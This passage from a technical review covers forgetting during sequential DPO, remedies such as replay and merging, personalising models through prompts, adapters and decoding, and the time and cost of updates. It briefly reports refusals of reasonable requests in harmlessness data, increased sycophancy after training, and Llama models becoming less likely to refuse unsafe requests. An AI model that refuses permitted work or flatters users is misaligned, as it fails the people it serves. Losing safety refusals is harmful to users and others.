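Bhandari and colleagues' study of sequential DPO is the most direct test of how a second round of training affects what the model learned in the first. Each round used the checkpoint from the previous round as its reference. Besides the two settings described earlier, they used PKU-SafeRLHF, where many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, and UltraFeedback's ratings for instruction following and honesty. They trained on the two objectives in both orders and tested both after each round.

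In the table, the margin is the average difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers, measured against the untouched base model. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. The base model scores 50% by definition.

| First objective, then second | Margin on the first, before and after round two | Accuracy on the first, before and after round two |
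|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| Verbosity, coherence (HelpSteer2) | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| Coherence, verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness (PKU) | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness (PKU) | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
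| Instruction following, honesty (UltraFeedback) | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| Honesty, instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

In the worst case, training on harmlessness after helpfulness erased about two-thirds of the first round's helpfulness gain. On UltraFeedback, the second round improved the first objective in both orders. When helpfulness came first on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin doubled while accuracy fell by almost 10 points. That can happen when a few pairs gain very large margins and many others fall below zero. A team that logged only the average margin would have missed the damage.

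Bhandari and colleagues also measured how training on each objective affects the other when it starts from the base model. Harmlessness training lowered the base model's helpfulness margin by 0.508. When the same training followed a round on helpfulness, it lowered the margin by 0.503. On UltraFeedback, instruction-following pairs raised the honesty margin by 7.471 from the base model and by 7.783 after a round on honesty. In all eight cases, the effect has the same direction from both starting points, though the sizes sometimes differ a lot. This suggests that much of the apparent forgetting is an effect the new pairs would have on any model, whatever it learned first. It also fits the earlier algebra, in which rewards add up when the last checkpoint is the reference. If that's right, changing the new pairs may fix the problem, for example by removing harmlessness pairs whose chosen answer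 refuses a reasonable request.

**Changes within an objective.** For each held-out pair, Bhandari and colleagues then compared the probabilities the model gave the two answers, averaged per token (a word or part of a word). After harmlessness training, the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one had grown for 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs and shrunk for most of the rest. On UltraFeedback, it had grown for about 80% of pairs. When the model was trained on verbosity and then coherence, the lead grew for 60.9% of the verbosity pairs, even though both measures in the table above had fallen. Whether verbosity suffered therefore depends on whether one adds up probabilities over a whole answer or averages them per token.

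They also sorted the pairs by the size of the lead after round one. In the helpfulness-then-harmlessness run, the quarter with the largest leads lost the most. Selection alone would cause some of this loss, since pairs picked for an unusually high score tend to fall back after any further change. But selection can't explain the UltraFeedback result, where the pairs with the largest leads gained the most.

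**Evidence from gradients.** The new and old gradients, described earlier as nearly at right angles, have cosines between −0.007 and +0.028, whereas directly opposed gradients would have a cosine of −1. Bhandari and colleagues call this suggestive evidence against direct conflict, but it may be weaker than that. The gradient from one small batch is mostly noise, and if the noise is ten times as large as the signal, the gradients of two exactly opposed objectives will have a cosine of only about −0.01. The paper doesn't report the cosine between two batches of the same objective, which would be a useful control.

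In a second diagnostic, round two moved the adapter at right angles to its position after round one, but this result is almost uninformative. Half of the matrices in a LoRA adapter start with random values, which usually give an adapter of this size a total length of about 48.9. After round one, the adapters measured between 48.8 and 49.4, so their position was almost entirely the random start, and practically any update would be at right angles to it.

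The study also covers only one 8-billion-parameter model, trained with adapters and a single random seed, and it scores fixed answers by their probability instead of having the model write new ones. The UltraFeedback runs took 875 steps per round, compared with about 281 for HH-RLHF, which may explain some of their larger margins. Most importantly for someone choosing between an update and retraining from scratch, neither the main text nor the appendix includes a model trained on both sets of pairs together. If such a model also reached only 58% on helpfulness, then about three-quarters of the drop from 66.1% to 55.4% would come from adding harmlessness as a goal, and only the remaining quarter from training on the two sets in sequence.

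### Six rounds in a row

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, do include joint training, and they run a longer sequence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on six tasks one after another: following instructions, answering as human experts do, harmlessness, helpfulness, a second safety dataset and truthfulness. DeepSeek-V3 judged the model's written answers against reference answers. These are the results on a 100-point scale:

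| Method | Backward transfer | Final average over six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −9.21 | 44.5 |
| Replay of old data | −6.66 | 49.1 |
| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | −11.82 | 46.2 |
| Adapters kept at right angles (O-LoRA) | −18.28 | 48.7 |
| Learned prompts for the tasks (L2P) | +3.26 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.31 | 57.4 |
| A separate model for each task | – | 54.8 |
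| Joint training on all six | – | 57.0 |

(The paper's own summary gives 39.7 for plain sequential training, but its six task scores average 44.5.)

The results for L2P and O-LoRA show that backward transfer is misleading by itself. L2P has the best backward transfer but produces the worst model. O-LoRA scored very highly on each task just after learning it, which left more room for its scores to fall. It therefore has the worst backward transfer but still ends up ahead of plain training.

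Some of the forgetting here came from supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. Each task began with three passes of supervised fine-tuning at a learning rate of 1e-4, followed by three passes of DPO at 5e-6, and no run used DPO alone. The supervised stage may well have done most of the damage, since its learning rate was 20 times higher.

Two of LifeAlign's three additions to sequential training are replay and a reweighted loss. For replay, the method keeps a buffer of up to 3,000 old examples and mixes them into each new round. The reweighting multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $(1-\sigma(r))^2$, where $r$ is the pair's margin in implicit reward. The factor is 0.91 for a pair the model ranks wrongly by 3, 0.25 for a pair with zero margin, and 0.002 for one it ranks correctly by 3, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect training. This requires the original model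 as the reference. If the last checkpoint were used instead, every margin would restart at zero, and well-learned old pairs would start with the same weight as new ones.

The third addition is a consolidation step after each round. LifeAlign takes the change that training made to the adapter, drops the smaller components as probable noise, halves the part of the rest that lies along the directions of earlier updates, and then adds the result to the model. This step seems to matter most. Replay alone gave a final score of 49.1. Adding only the changed loss raised it to 51.8, adding only consolidation raised it to 55.6, and adding both raised it to 57.4.

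LifeAlign's advantage over plain replay was much smaller on other models, at 8.3 points on Qwen, 3.5 on Llama 3.1 and 0.7 on Mistral. Its backward transfer on Mistral was also slightly negative. Plain replay may be good enough for many teams.

### Whether DPO overfits replayed pairs

*COPR* (2024) argues that replay and DPO work badly together. The DPO loss on a labelled pair keeps falling as the margin grows, with no point at which the pair counts as learned. If the same few old pairs are replayed over many rounds, their margins keep widening, and the model may memorise them instead of retaining the general preference they reflect.

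COPR replaces this open-ended push with a fixed target. It assigns each answer to a prompt a fixed score based on its rank, +0.5 and −0.5 for a pair. It then multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. If the previous policy found both answers equally likely and beta is 1, the target is a 73% share for the chosen answer. Training moves the model towards 73%, and back if it overshoots. In later rounds, a penalty grows whenever the model is further from its old targets than it was at the start of the round.

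The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, then Reddit summaries, then positive film reviews, replaying 5% of the old data. On a scale from 0 to 1, COPR finished with an average of 0.774, compared with 0.758 for DPO with replay and 0.786 for retraining with RLHF on everything. Its backward transfer was −0.029, slightly worse than DPO's −0.024. COPR therefore scored higher than DPO mainly because it learned each task better initially. This counts in COPR's favour, but it doesn't show that DPO overfits replayed pairs. The comparison also lacks a DPO run without replay, which would show how much replay helped.

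COPR did almost as well when it replayed 1% of the old data as when it replayed 10%, with final averages of 0.764 and 0.784. For the dialogue task, 1% is about 350 examples.

CPPO (2024), an earlier method from an overlapping group of researchers, keeps the PPO step of RLHF but changes how much each sample contributes to learning. Its original test used two parts of a single summarisation dataset, so the data changed only mildly. When Li and colleagues re-implemented it for their six tasks, it reached a backward transfer of −10.20 and a final score of 46.1, little better than plain sequential training.

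### General abilities mostly survive DPO

The losses so far concern earlier preferences. Knowledge and general skills seem to hold up better under DPO, as long as the update doesn't include supervised fine-tuning.

Thede and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on seven models already tuned by their makers to follow instructions, a situation close to that of a team planning an update. In a comparison with the same amount of data, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size, the average loss was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with supervised fine-tuning. DPO also repaired some of the damage when it came second. Llama models lost 13.5% on instruction following after supervised fine-tuning, but only 1.7% after subsequent DPO.

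DPO caused little damage on average, but users would notice some of the losses. Multilingual scores fell by about 9% in the worst-affected models, and Llama models became 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests, which was unintended. The main DPO runs also used conservative settings, with one pass at a learning rate of 2e-7, the released model as a fixed reference, and a small supervised term in the loss. Bhandari and colleagues trained their adapters at 5e-5. Adapters need a higher rate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a more aggressive update could plausibly do more damage than Thede and colleagues found.

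Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) come to a similar view in *Thomson*, a technical report on a family of models from the information company Thomson Reuters. They found that supervised fine-tuning could quickly degrade general abilities even with replay, whereas DPO was much more robust, so they dropped the separate supervised stage. They give no figures for that comparison, and several of them also worked on CapTrack, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. After their first DPO stage, coding fell by 2.9% and writing by 3.3%, while multilingual ability rose by 9.1% and reasoning by 5.1%.

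The multilingual gain contrasts with the losses in CapTrack. Chen and colleagues had added rehearsal pairs in mathematics, science, safety and other languages to restore what earlier training had weakened. They didn't isolate the effect of these pairs, but DPO seems to protect or repair an ability when the data includes it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes using preference pairs to update a model's factual knowledge. Its DPO stage changed the average over six general benchmarks by only −0.008, far less than the measurement error of 0.5. However, half of the training data was replay, and the effect of that replay is also unclear.

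Harmon and colleagues looked at almost 30 combinations of model and training, mostly ones that developers had already released. They found low to moderate forgetting, well below what earlier laboratory studies of sequential training had suggested, and often large gains in mathematics and logic. Losses were highest for questions about culture and general knowledge. This is evidence that present-day training, with large and varied datasets, doesn't usually destroy what a model knows. It doesn't test sequential DPO, however, since the pipelines were instruction tuning, further pretraining and training on worked reasoning. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024), one of the earlier studies they list, analyses the forgetting when supervised fine-tuning and DPO run one after the other. Harmon and colleagues class its effect as low, at about 2% on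 MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

### Why training on the model's own answers does less damage

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or a reinforcement learning method, GRPO. They used the same prompts for both methods and tried dozens of settings for each. At equal skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning had lost many.

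The difference seems to come from how far each method moves the model. Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test in which a network classified handwritten digits as even or odd by naming a digit, and any digit of the correct parity was accepted. For a picture of a 4, "0" was as correct as "4". Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers the network already tends to give. Supervised labels may require "0" when the network tends to answer "4", so reaching the same accuracy takes a larger change. Across both methods, the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this test, and 71% in the language models.

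They then trained the network on supervised labels chosen to stay as close as possible to what it already did. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Keeping the change small therefore protects old abilities, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

DPO uses rejected answers, as reinforcement learning does, but its pairs are usually fixed in advance, like the data in supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that methods that trained on fresh answers from the model itself forgot less, whether or not they used negative examples such as rejected answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that the model's own data is the main protection against forgetting, but that the data need not be fresh at every step. Supervised training on answers generated at the start of each pass was enough to limit forgetting, while training on answers generated once,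 by the starting model, led to severe forgetting. This is another reason for a DPO team to collect new answers partway through a long update.

Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar forgetting from supervised and reinforcement learning when both used worked reasoning as training data. They compared released models whose data differed in many ways, so the controlled experiments are probably better evidence of what causes forgetting. In practice, though, the choice of data may easily matter more than the choice of method.

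The link with KL divergence gives teams a warning sign that is easy to compute and needs no old data. The team has the old model answer some of the new prompts, then compares the probabilities the old and new models assign to those answers. If the new model's probabilities are far lower, the change is large, and wider tests are urgent. The measure can't identify which ability has suffered. It is also harder to interpret when preferences have reversed, because the update is then meant to change answers to the new prompts a lot.

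### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What the team must keep | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A sample of old pairs | 25% more training if old pairs are a fifth of the mix, twice as much if they are half |
| Penalty on changing important weights | The old weights, and an importance value for each | A pass over old data to estimate importance |
| Penalty towards old targets, as in COPR | Old examples and the old policy's probabilities for them | About the same as replay |
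| Separate adapters | One adapter per round | Little in training, but something must choose or combine adapters when the model is in use |
| Merging old and new weights | The last checkpoint | No training, but a round of tests for each mix |
| Fresh answers during the run | Nothing old | Generating and labelling more answers |

Replay has the best support and is the simplest to run. It reduced forgetting in Li and colleagues' comparison, and a small share of old data was enough in COPR's. Its main drawback is that the old data must be kept. Old pairs may come from user conversations that the company has promised to delete, and Li and colleagues name a version without stored data as future work for this reason. When the last checkpoint is the reference, replayed pairs also strengthen the old preference further instead of just maintaining it, so the risk of ever-wider margins described in COPR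 is most plausible in that case.

Penalizing changes to important weights has had mixed results. In COPR's experiments with supervised fine-tuning, one such method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), cut the loss of earlier performance from −0.043 to −0.013. In Li and colleagues' test, EWC had worse backward transfer than plain training but a slightly better final score.

Thede and colleagues found that models with smaller LoRA adapters forgot less but also learned less of the new domain. Merging had the same drawback. A mix of 30% new weights and 70% old, for example, keeps more of the old behaviour but loses part of the update. They ran both tests after supervised fine-tuning, where the damage was greatest, so the trade-off might be milder after DPO. Harmon and colleagues also found merging unreliable.

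Chen and colleagues had more success with merging after further pretraining on up to 200 billion tokens. They trained hard, then kept only a small share of the new weights. After the usual post-training, this beat cautious training on both new and old abilities. A preference update is a far smaller change, and nobody seems to have tested this method on one. But merging takes so little compute that it is worth trying when the tests show a loss and the old data is gone.

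DPO can also be used to repair the damage. *$\phi$-DPO* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, uses the previous model as the reference and trains on pairs in which the chosen answer shows an ability the model should keep and the rejected answer shows that ability forgotten. A team could build similar pairs from its own tests by taking the prompts on which the update made answers worse and marking the old model's answer as chosen and the new model's as rejected. This needs few new human labels if the old answers were good.

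All of these remedies preserve old behaviour whether or not anyone still wants it, so a team whose users have changed their minds should replay only the old preference pairs that still match what those users prefer.

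## Changing behaviour without changing the weights

A team can leave the model's weights alone and instead change the text the model reads, the way the software picks each word, or the adapter that runs with the model. This is the only kind of adaptation that is close to immediate, because it affects the very next answer. The team can undo the change just as quickly, and the model can't permanently forget anything because its weights stay the same.

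### Instructions and examples in the prompt

A language model computes the probability of each next word from all the text before it, so adding text to the prompt changes those probabilities without changing any weights. A company can write "do not open with an apology" into the system prompt, the text that the software puts before every conversation. If the preference is hard to put into words, the company can instead paste in a few preference pairs with the preferred answers marked.

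Describing the user in the prompt doesn't always help. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as Meta released it, and another had a description of the user in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues had trained the other two with DPO on everyone's earlier ratings. For one of these, they also trained ten short vectors per user, which were added before that user's prompts.

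| Version | Share of first answers people liked best |
|---|---|
| DPO with vectors for each user | 31.8% |
| DPO on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Unchanged model | 22.0% |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

The description made people like the model less, apparently because it made the answers shorter. The prompted model's answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the unchanged model and 355 for the DPO models, and each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between the prompted and unchanged models in people's choices and rankings. The prompts described a person's age, job or past ratings. A clear instruction, such as a rule about apologies, might well do better because it is more specific.

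The two DPO versions scored nearly the same, so most of the gain from training came from preferences that people had in common. Training also increased the models' sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale. 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still applied, which suggests that individual preferences, at least the ones people can state, change slowly.

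### How reliably models follow preferences in a long conversation

An instruction takes effect immediately, but the model may stop following it as the conversation grows. An early test, in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, by Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), had a user state a preference, talk about other things, then ask a question that a generic answer would get wrong. For example, a user who dislikes jazz might later ask what to do in New Orleans. These are the shares of answers about restaurants that respected the preference, with and without a one-sentence reminder to consider it:

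| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, the models often had the information but didn't use it until they were given the reminder. At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder helped only o1-preview.

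These models are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on conversations with synthetic users. The models followed preferences less well when the context was longer and when users only hinted at what they liked. For GPT-5, a reminder worked about as well as more elaborate methods at 142,000 tokens. At 247,000 tokens, searching the history and pasting the most relevant turns into the prompt worked better.

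*SEQUOR*, by Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), tests how well models follow explicit rules rather than users' tastes. Ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had to follow rules from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky", for 50 turns. With one rule given at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. When users added rules during the chat, up to a total of three, average accuracy fell by 63%. Gemini performed best of the eleven, but its accuracy still fell by up to 12% with one rule and 40% when rules accumulated.

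Part of the loss with three rules comes from the test. An AI judge checked each rule separately, and in a trial it rejected 11.5% of answers written to comply. If these errors are independent, a model that always complied would pass about 88% of the time with one rule and 69% with three.

In *SEQUOR*, when users replaced one rule with another, average accuracy immediately returned to its first-turn level, but then often fell faster than before. A team can probably limit this decline by having its software repeat the current rule before each answer.

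### Prompts that grow too long

A one-line rule about apologies fits easily in a prompt, but a record of everything a user has said may not. Even when the full record fits, it can use far more tokens than a summary. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, reports that on one task GPT-5.5 used about 4.3 million tokens with the full history and 47,000 with a compact written memory. The compact memory slightly increased GPT-5.5's time per query, from 22.4 seconds to 24.4, but cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 29.0 seconds to 15.1.

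A much shorter record may be nearly as useful. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) compares full histories with extracts and summaries of 8,000 characters, about 5% of the text. Neither GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy nor Claude Opus 5.5's differed significantly between the full and shortened histories. But the test had only 30 questions for each of six types of preference, so it could easily miss a modest loss of accuracy.

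The gap was large, however, when users had asked the assistant to forget something. On these questions, both models scored 16.7 points lower with retrieved extracts than with the full history, a difference of five questions out of 30. The search may have found the original statement but missed the later request to forget it. When a user's preference changes, deleting the old statement from the stored memory is therefore safer than adding a newer one that contradicts it.

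Models also apply remembered preferences where they don't belong. A user who dislikes jazz might still want a list of jazz clubs for a visiting friend. *PairPref* (2026) tests models on 1,227 pairs of situations in which a preference should guide only one of the two answers. Models could often pick the appropriate reply from a list, but when they wrote their own, they applied the preference in both situations.

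### Preferences that nobody has stated

A team can't write an instruction for a preference it doesn't know about. The model would have to infer the preference from people's behaviour, and current models are only moderately good at this. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 42 people log their daily lives for four to six weeks and answer 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers then asked 54 models to predict the answers.

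With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. With the whole log, they averaged 47.2%, and the best model reached 55.0%. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score, 73.2%, but only when it also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers. About half the logged events were synthetic.

A score of 100% may be impossible for any model, because people aren't fully consistent. When Kirk and colleagues had participants both rate and rank the same four models, the two methods agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time.

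### Training a model in advance to read a few preferences

Ordinary training gives models little practice at inferring a person's taste from preference pairs. In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to do this. Each training step picks one user, puts up to eight of that user's labelled pairs in the prompt, and applies a preference loss (DPO or IPO) to another pair from the same user. Because different users prefer different answers to the same question, the model can lower its loss by learning to use the pairs in the prompt. After training, a new user labels four or eight pairs, which go into the prompt, and the model adapts without further changes to its weights.

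This takes far more users than a team could easily recruit, so Singh and colleagues invented them. For their test on general questions, they created 1,500 users in these steps:

- A language model writes a short description of each user from an age, a location and a gender.
- For a question such as what to do this weekend, a model lists different viewpoints (visit a museum, go for a hike) and writes an answer from each.
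- GPT-4o decides which of two answers the user would prefer. It does this twice with the order swapped, and the pair is dropped if the verdict changes.
- If the description doesn't settle the choice, GPT-4o picks an answer at random and adds a matching detail to the description, so that later labels will be consistent.

The last step makes the labels much more predictable. Across three tasks, the process produced more than a million preference pairs.

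On general questions, GPT-4o compared each method's answers with those of the untuned model, using the synthetic user's description:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| User's pairs in the prompt, no special training | 63.2% |
| Ordinary IPO training | 72.4% |
| FSPO with eight pairs | 82.6% |
| FSPO, first writing a description of the user | 90.3% |
| Untuned model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

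Ordinary IPO gives every user the same model, so roughly two-thirds of FSPO's gain over the untuned model may have little to do with the individual user. The last two rows suggest that the main difficulty is working out what the user wants, since an ordinary prompt works as well as FSPO once someone has written that down accurately.

FSPO also did well on the other two tasks. When explaining topics to people with different educational backgrounds, it won 91.8% of the time on the harder version of the task, while an untrained model with the same pairs in its prompt won 81.4%. When writing reviews to a user's taste, it won 80.4% of the time with eight pairs. Its win rate fell to 73.6% for users who combined traits the model had seen only separately, such as preferring reviews that were both short and negative.

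Because GPT-4o helped to label the training data and judged the results, these figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. The test with 50 people is more convincing. They labelled some pairs and then compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO to the untuned model 68% of the time, and to a model with supervised fine-tuning 72% of the time. They didn't compare FSPO with ordinary IPO or with an untuned model given the pairs in its prompt, so it is unclear how much of FSPO's lead came from adapting to each person.

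FSPO's speed at use depends on the training beforehand. With a tenth of the preference data, the win rate on general questions was 70.1%, below that of ordinary IPO. The number of pairs in the prompt matters too:

| Pairs from the user | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 65.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 82.6% |

With four pairs or fewer, FSPO did no better than ordinary IPO on this task. Eight yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user, so the model has to infer the rest of a user's preferences from what it learned about synthetic users. It may miss a preference unlike any of theirs, such as a company's new rule on citing sources.

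In principle, a user who changes their mind can replace the old pairs in the prompt with new ones. Singh and colleagues didn't test this, or a prompt in which old and new pairs conflict.

### Steering word choice during generation

Software can also adjust the model's probabilities as it writes. Let $\pi(w \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the model continues the partial answer $y$ with the word $w$, and let $V(x, y, w)$ be a prediction of the finished answer's score if it does. The software then draws the next word from

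$$\pi_{\text{steered}}(w \mid x, y) \propto \pi(w \mid x, y)\, e^{\lambda V(x, y, w)}$$

This has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF and DPO. The strength $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$, except that the team can change $\lambda$ for each request.

Suppose the original model would open its reply with "Sorry" 60% of the time, and $V$ predicts a score 2 points lower for replies that do. The chance of "Sorry" falls to about 17% with $\lambda$ at 1 and about 3% with $\lambda$ at 2. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 restores the original model.

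*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) explains that some methods make this prediction with a classifier trained to recognise a wanted quality in unfinished text, and others with a network trained to estimate the final reward. Another group of methods compares two language models and favours words to which one assigns a higher probability than the other does. With all of these methods, a new preference usually means training or adjusting the second model first. *REAR* (2026) describes a method that needs no training because it derives the reward from the base model's own probabilities.

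Steering makes every answer slower, because the software has to score several candidate words at each step. It also needs access to the model's word probabilities, which many hosted services restrict. Picking the best of several finished answers with a reward model, as described earlier, needs neither the word-by-word scoring nor the probabilities, but the model has to generate far more text.

### Switching between stored adapters

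A server can keep one copy of a large model in memory and add a different LoRA adapter for each request. Switching is fast because an adapter is small. For an 8-billion-parameter model, an adapter with 42 million weights takes about 84 megabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. But storing a separate adapter for each of ten thousand users would take 840 gigabytes, and each adapter has to be trained before the server can switch to it.

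Training one adapter per user also leaves less data for each adapter. *SimGuide* (2026) compares ten adapters, one for each of ten synthetic users, with three shared ones for work, family and health. The shared adapters did slightly better, even though the small classifier that chose among them was right only 72% of the time. On ROUGE-L, a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with a reference answer, they improved on the base model by 0.214, compared with 0.187 for the personal adapters. The comparison used only 100 test examples, but the result fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that pooled preferences provide most of the benefit.

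*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes P2P, a method in which a separate network generates a full set of adapter weights from a new user's profile and relevant history, without training on that user. As with FSPO, adaptation is quick because developers have already trained a network on many other users.

### When the weights have to change

A prompt is the right first choice when someone can state the preference in a few sentences, especially if it applies to one user or one style. The team can test the prompt the same day, and if the model follows it reliably in conversations of realistic length, training may be unnecessary. Stored adapters are better for a few stable groups, such as a legal and a marketing department, when each group has enough preference pairs of its own and the software can tell which group a request comes from.

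Training is more likely to be worthwhile when all users should get the new behaviour for a long time. An instruction of 500 tokens adds 500 million tokens a day to a service with a million daily requests, though reusing stored computations can reduce the work of processing them. Training is also the better choice when people can recognise the answers they like but can't explain why, and examples in the prompt don't convey the preference. The same applies when the instructions have become too long, or so numerous that the model keeps failing to follow some of them.

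A team can combine prompting with training. It can put a rule in the prompt now, collect preference pairs while the rule is in force, and train on them later. Alternatively, it can turn the rule itself into a training reward. After either kind of training, it should test the model with the rule removed from the prompt. If the rule stays, its effect may add to that of the new weights. For example, a model trained to be brief may become curt if the prompt also tells it to be brief.

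## Counting the time and cost from new labels to release

To update a model's weights, a team collects answers, has them labelled, trains the model, evaluates the result and releases it. DPO mainly shortens the training stage, which is usually short already.

### Arithmetic for 10,000 pairs

Suppose a team updates a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 new preference pairs. Each answer has 500 tokens, so the pairs contain 10 million answer tokens. The team has one GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is realistic for well-tuned software on an Nvidia H100. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports that pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model ran at about 43% of the hardware's maximum, which on an H100 is just over 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

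Training on one token takes about 6 operations per parameter. The forward pass, which computes the model's probabilities, takes 2, and the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes 4. DPO adds a forward pass through the reference model, which makes 8:

$$\frac{8 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 1600 \text{ seconds} \approx 27 \text{ minutes}$$

For RLHF, suppose the team has fitted the reward model and the policy then generates 40,000 answers, totaling 20 million tokens. Each token takes about 12 operations per parameter: 2 to generate it, 2 to score it with a reward model of the same size, 2 to run the reference model on it, and 6 to train the policy on it.

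| Step | Operations per parameter per token | Tokens | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8 | 10 million | 27 minutes |
| Fitting a reward model | 6 | 10 million | 20 minutes |
| Training the policy against it | 12 | 20 million | 80 minutes |

Using PPO with a value model as large as the policy adds about 40 minutes. The 80-minute estimate is also too low because a model writes its answers one token at a time, so the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating.

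All these figures exclude processing the prompts, loading the model, saving checkpoints and communicating between GPUs. A 500-token prompt would double DPO's time, since the software normally processes the prompt once with each answer.

Human labelling takes far longer. Two answers of 500 tokens come to roughly 750 words, which take about three minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At 2 to 5 minutes per pair, 10,000 pairs take between 333 and 833 hours. Ten people working seven hours a day would need 5 to 12 working days. (The one minute per pair assumed earlier would suit much shorter answers.)

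Labelling also costs far more than training. At $2 per H100-hour, the price used in *Olmo 3*, the DPO run costs less than a dollar. If labellers cost $20 an hour, the labels cost between $6,700 and $16,700.

### Training times that researchers have published

Real DPO runs take several times longer than this estimate. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model nine times on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The nine runs used 169 H100-hours, or about 19 per run. That is 3.1 H100-hours per 10,000 pairs, seven times the estimate. Longer texts may explain part of the gap, but overheads probably explain a lot of it, because nine runs with a 14-billion-parameter model used slightly less time, 165 H100-hours.

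*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a similar figure for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One pass of DPO over UltraFeedback took 4 hours and 20 minutes on four A100s, an older type of GPU. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so that is 2.8 GPU-hours per 10,000 pairs. The paper's timings also fit the operation counts. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, should need 6 operations instead of 8, or 25% fewer, and it took 27% less time on the same hardware.

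So 10,000 pairs take about 3 GPU-hours in practice. This is still about 1% of the lowest estimate for human labelling.

Reinforcement learning takes considerably more compute than DPO. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), three passes over the training data took an estimated 32.6 hours with DPO on one H100, and about 80 hours with GRPO on two to four H100s. GRPO therefore used five to ten times as many GPU-hours.

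Most of the difference seems to come from generating answers. The method in *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) runs three backward passes for each batch of answers, but its steps take only about 1.5 times as long as GRPO steps. If only the training part of the step tripled, generation must take about three-quarters of a GRPO step. In the worked example, everything except generation takes 67 minutes, so at that ratio the whole policy run would take nearly four and a half hours instead of 80 minutes.

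Fitting the reward model takes less time than training the policy. *Range-GRPO* (2026) reports that a comparison method called UARM took 2.6 hours to prepare its reward model and about 16.4 hours to train the policy. DPO therefore probably saves more time by not generating answers than by not refitting a reward model.

Some reinforcement learning runs are far larger than any of these. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO with a 9-billion-parameter model took 90 hours on 64 H100s, or 5,760 GPU-hours. A model with less than a tenth as many parameters still took 61 hours, so using a small model doesn't guarantee a quick run.

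### Choosing settings and evaluating the result

A team will usually need more than one training run, because the best learning rate and beta depend on the data. Mahadik and colleagues tried the same nine combinations of learning rate and beta on two preference datasets. With the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the combination that worked best on the first dataset was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. They had only two datasets and ran each combination once, so such complete reversals may be unusual. Still, the settings from a team's last update may not suit a new batch of pairs.

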